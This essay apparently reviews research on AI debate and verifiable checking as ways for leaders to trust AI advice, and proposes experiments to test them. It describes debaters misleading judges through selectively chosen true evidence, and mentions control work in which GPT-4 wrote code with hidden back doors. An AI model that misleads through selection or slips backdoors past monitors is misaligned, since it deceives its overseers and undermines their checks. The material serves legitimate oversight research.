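A debate can reach the correct verdict through accurate statements and still mislead a leader about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so could prove it in several ways but chooses evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. Since the debate is about safety, the opponent gains nothing by contesting the hint.

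Holland and colleagues prove that this can happen in a mathematical model of debate with many small steps. At each step the debater states a probability, and the opponent can stop the debate if that probability is too far from the truth. The debater shifts every probability in the same direction, by too little to make an honest opponent object. Each shift reveals almost nothing, but over many steps the shifts can convey a good deal about a matter that nobody asked about, while barely changing the debater's chance of winning.

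As a partial remedy, they let the opponent object to a consistent lean across many steps. The smallest lean that the opponent can expose shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so looking at 100 steps together can expose a lean a tenth as large as looking at a single step can. The judge has to do more work, and the rule stops only this way of passing on information. The proof also covers only what the record of the debate reveals. They did not test whether a human judge would notice the hint or come to believe it.

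A minister could easily meet the same tactic in plain language. An adviser who wants the schools closed and also dislikes private schools could take every example of an outbreak from a private school. Closing the schools might be right, but the minister would leave the meeting with a worse opinion of private schools and no good reason for it. Rules that punish false statements would not prevent this, because all the examples would be true.

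### When one adviser is enough

A leader may not need a second adviser if the first one's claims are easy to test. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person can safely accept a claim from a single AI system whose reasoning they could not have produced. The person ignores how convincing the system sounds and relies on checks. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the system says in reply. The person accepts the claim once it passes enough checks and rejects it as soon as it fails one.

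In the main example, an AI system says that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, then picks one at random and checks it against the original records. If the schedule breaks one requirement out of 100, a random check has a 1% chance of landing on it. Suppose the organizer carries out checks correctly 90% of the time and accepts at most a 5% risk of approving a bad schedule. Each check that finds no problem is such weak evidence that the organizer needs more than 300 of them. Checking the whole list twice would take only 200 checks, and would catch the conflict 99% of the time if the organizer's errors were independent.

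The method works much better when each check has a good chance of exposing a false claim. If each check would do so half the time and the person makes no mistakes, five successful checks reduce the risk to about 3%. Longer reviews also give the person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake.

This approach suits parts of policy advice. If an AI system claims that every school in a reopening plan will have enough teachers, an official can compare the plan with staff records. But no check has a known chance of exposing an error in the claim that the closure does more good than harm. Zhang and colleagues list "contested judgments" among the matters their guarantees do not cover, and they have not yet tested whether people can carry out the checks reliably.

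In simulations without the prescribed checks, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable AI model. On difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's right answers and 15% of its wrong ones without any change. On a harder set of questions, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so an answer it accepted was no more likely to be right. A minister who questions an AI system about epidemiology without being able to check the replies may be in a similar position.

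*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), which offers guidance to policymakers, recommends treating a language model's output as unverified until someone has checked it. It also advises governments to keep the ability to do the work without AI. A ministry that saves money by letting its epidemiologists go will lose the people who could check the output.

### Tests that would bear on transfer

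*What's important in AI for epistemics* argues for showing governments and leading AI companies early what AI advice can do, because their decisions will matter so much when AI transforms society. But a demonstration can impress a government without establishing that the advice is good. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, supports the use of AI advisers but lists validation among the reasons for doubt, since it may be too hard to confirm that their policy suggestions are wise and accurate. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* compares models' reasoning with official reasoning from the Romanian Senate, but this only partly solves the problem, because the official reasoning may be wrong.

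Researchers could start with forecasts, asking several hundred questions whose answers will arrive within months, such as whether a region's hospital admissions will pass a certain number by a certain date. One group of judges would state probabilities before and after a debate. A second group would hear from a single adviser who chose which answer to defend, and a third would see only both advisers' estimates. Shulman suggests a faster version, in which researchers ask a model about events that happened after the known cutoff date of its training data. Shulman also warns that there is only one history. A hundred questions about one epidemic may all depend on whether one new variant spreads, so the questions should come from many unrelated subjects.

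Forecasts of this kind do not test whether a judge can tell what a policy would change. Researchers could test this with past policy trials, in which officials or scientists chose at random who would receive a programme and then compared the results. The judge would read a description of the programme, hear two AI systems argue about whether it worked, and give a verdict before seeing the result. The trials would have to be unknown to the judge and too recent for either debater to have learned the results in training. This would come closer to the minister's problem than any experiment so far, but it could not cover decisions that cannot be randomised, such as whether to go to war.

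Planted errors would show whether debate catches mistakes that matter. Researchers could take a sound briefing on school closures, change one figure so that the recommendation flips, and give the altered briefing to both debaters without telling them about the change. If debates regularly failed to expose the error, having an opponent would protect judges less than the experiments suggest. Other versions could contain harmless errors, to see whether judges overreact to them. Shulman favours a harsher test, which is to train an AI system to deceive while appearing to follow the rules of good argument, and to keep strengthening the rules until it can no longer deceive. He cites early work of this kind at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, where researchers had GPT-4 write programs with hidden back doors and tested ways to get usable code without letting any back doors through. They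 made some progress but did not stop all of them.

Researchers could test for misleading impressions by quizzing judges afterwards on facts that neither side had argued about. Shulman proposes a similar test for news articles, which can leave readers with false beliefs even if they contain no false sentences. Judges of the school debate could estimate how common outbreaks were in private and in state schools. If their estimates were further from the official figures than those of people who had not heard the debate, one of the advisers had probably misled them.

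Using judges with opposed politics would help separate facts from values. Strong supporters and strong opponents of the closure would answer the four factual questions and say how many pupil-months a life is worth, both before and after a debate about it. If debate works as its advocates hope, the two groups should move closer together on the facts, and towards the right answers where these are known. A debate confined to the facts should have little effect on how many pupil-months they think a life is worth. If that number also changes, the debaters are influencing the judges' values, and the minister should know this.

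Researchers could use a simulated epidemic to test whether better facts lead to better decisions. Because they would write the simulation, they would know how many lives a school closure would save and how much learning pupils would lose. They would tell each judge to treat a life as worth 100 pupil-months, so that each decision could be marked right or wrong. One group of judges would hear a separate debate on each of the four facts, another would hear one debate about the whole decision, and a third would get the advisers' estimates and a calculator. If the third group made the best decisions, a minister would have good reason to ask for the estimates before asking for a debate.
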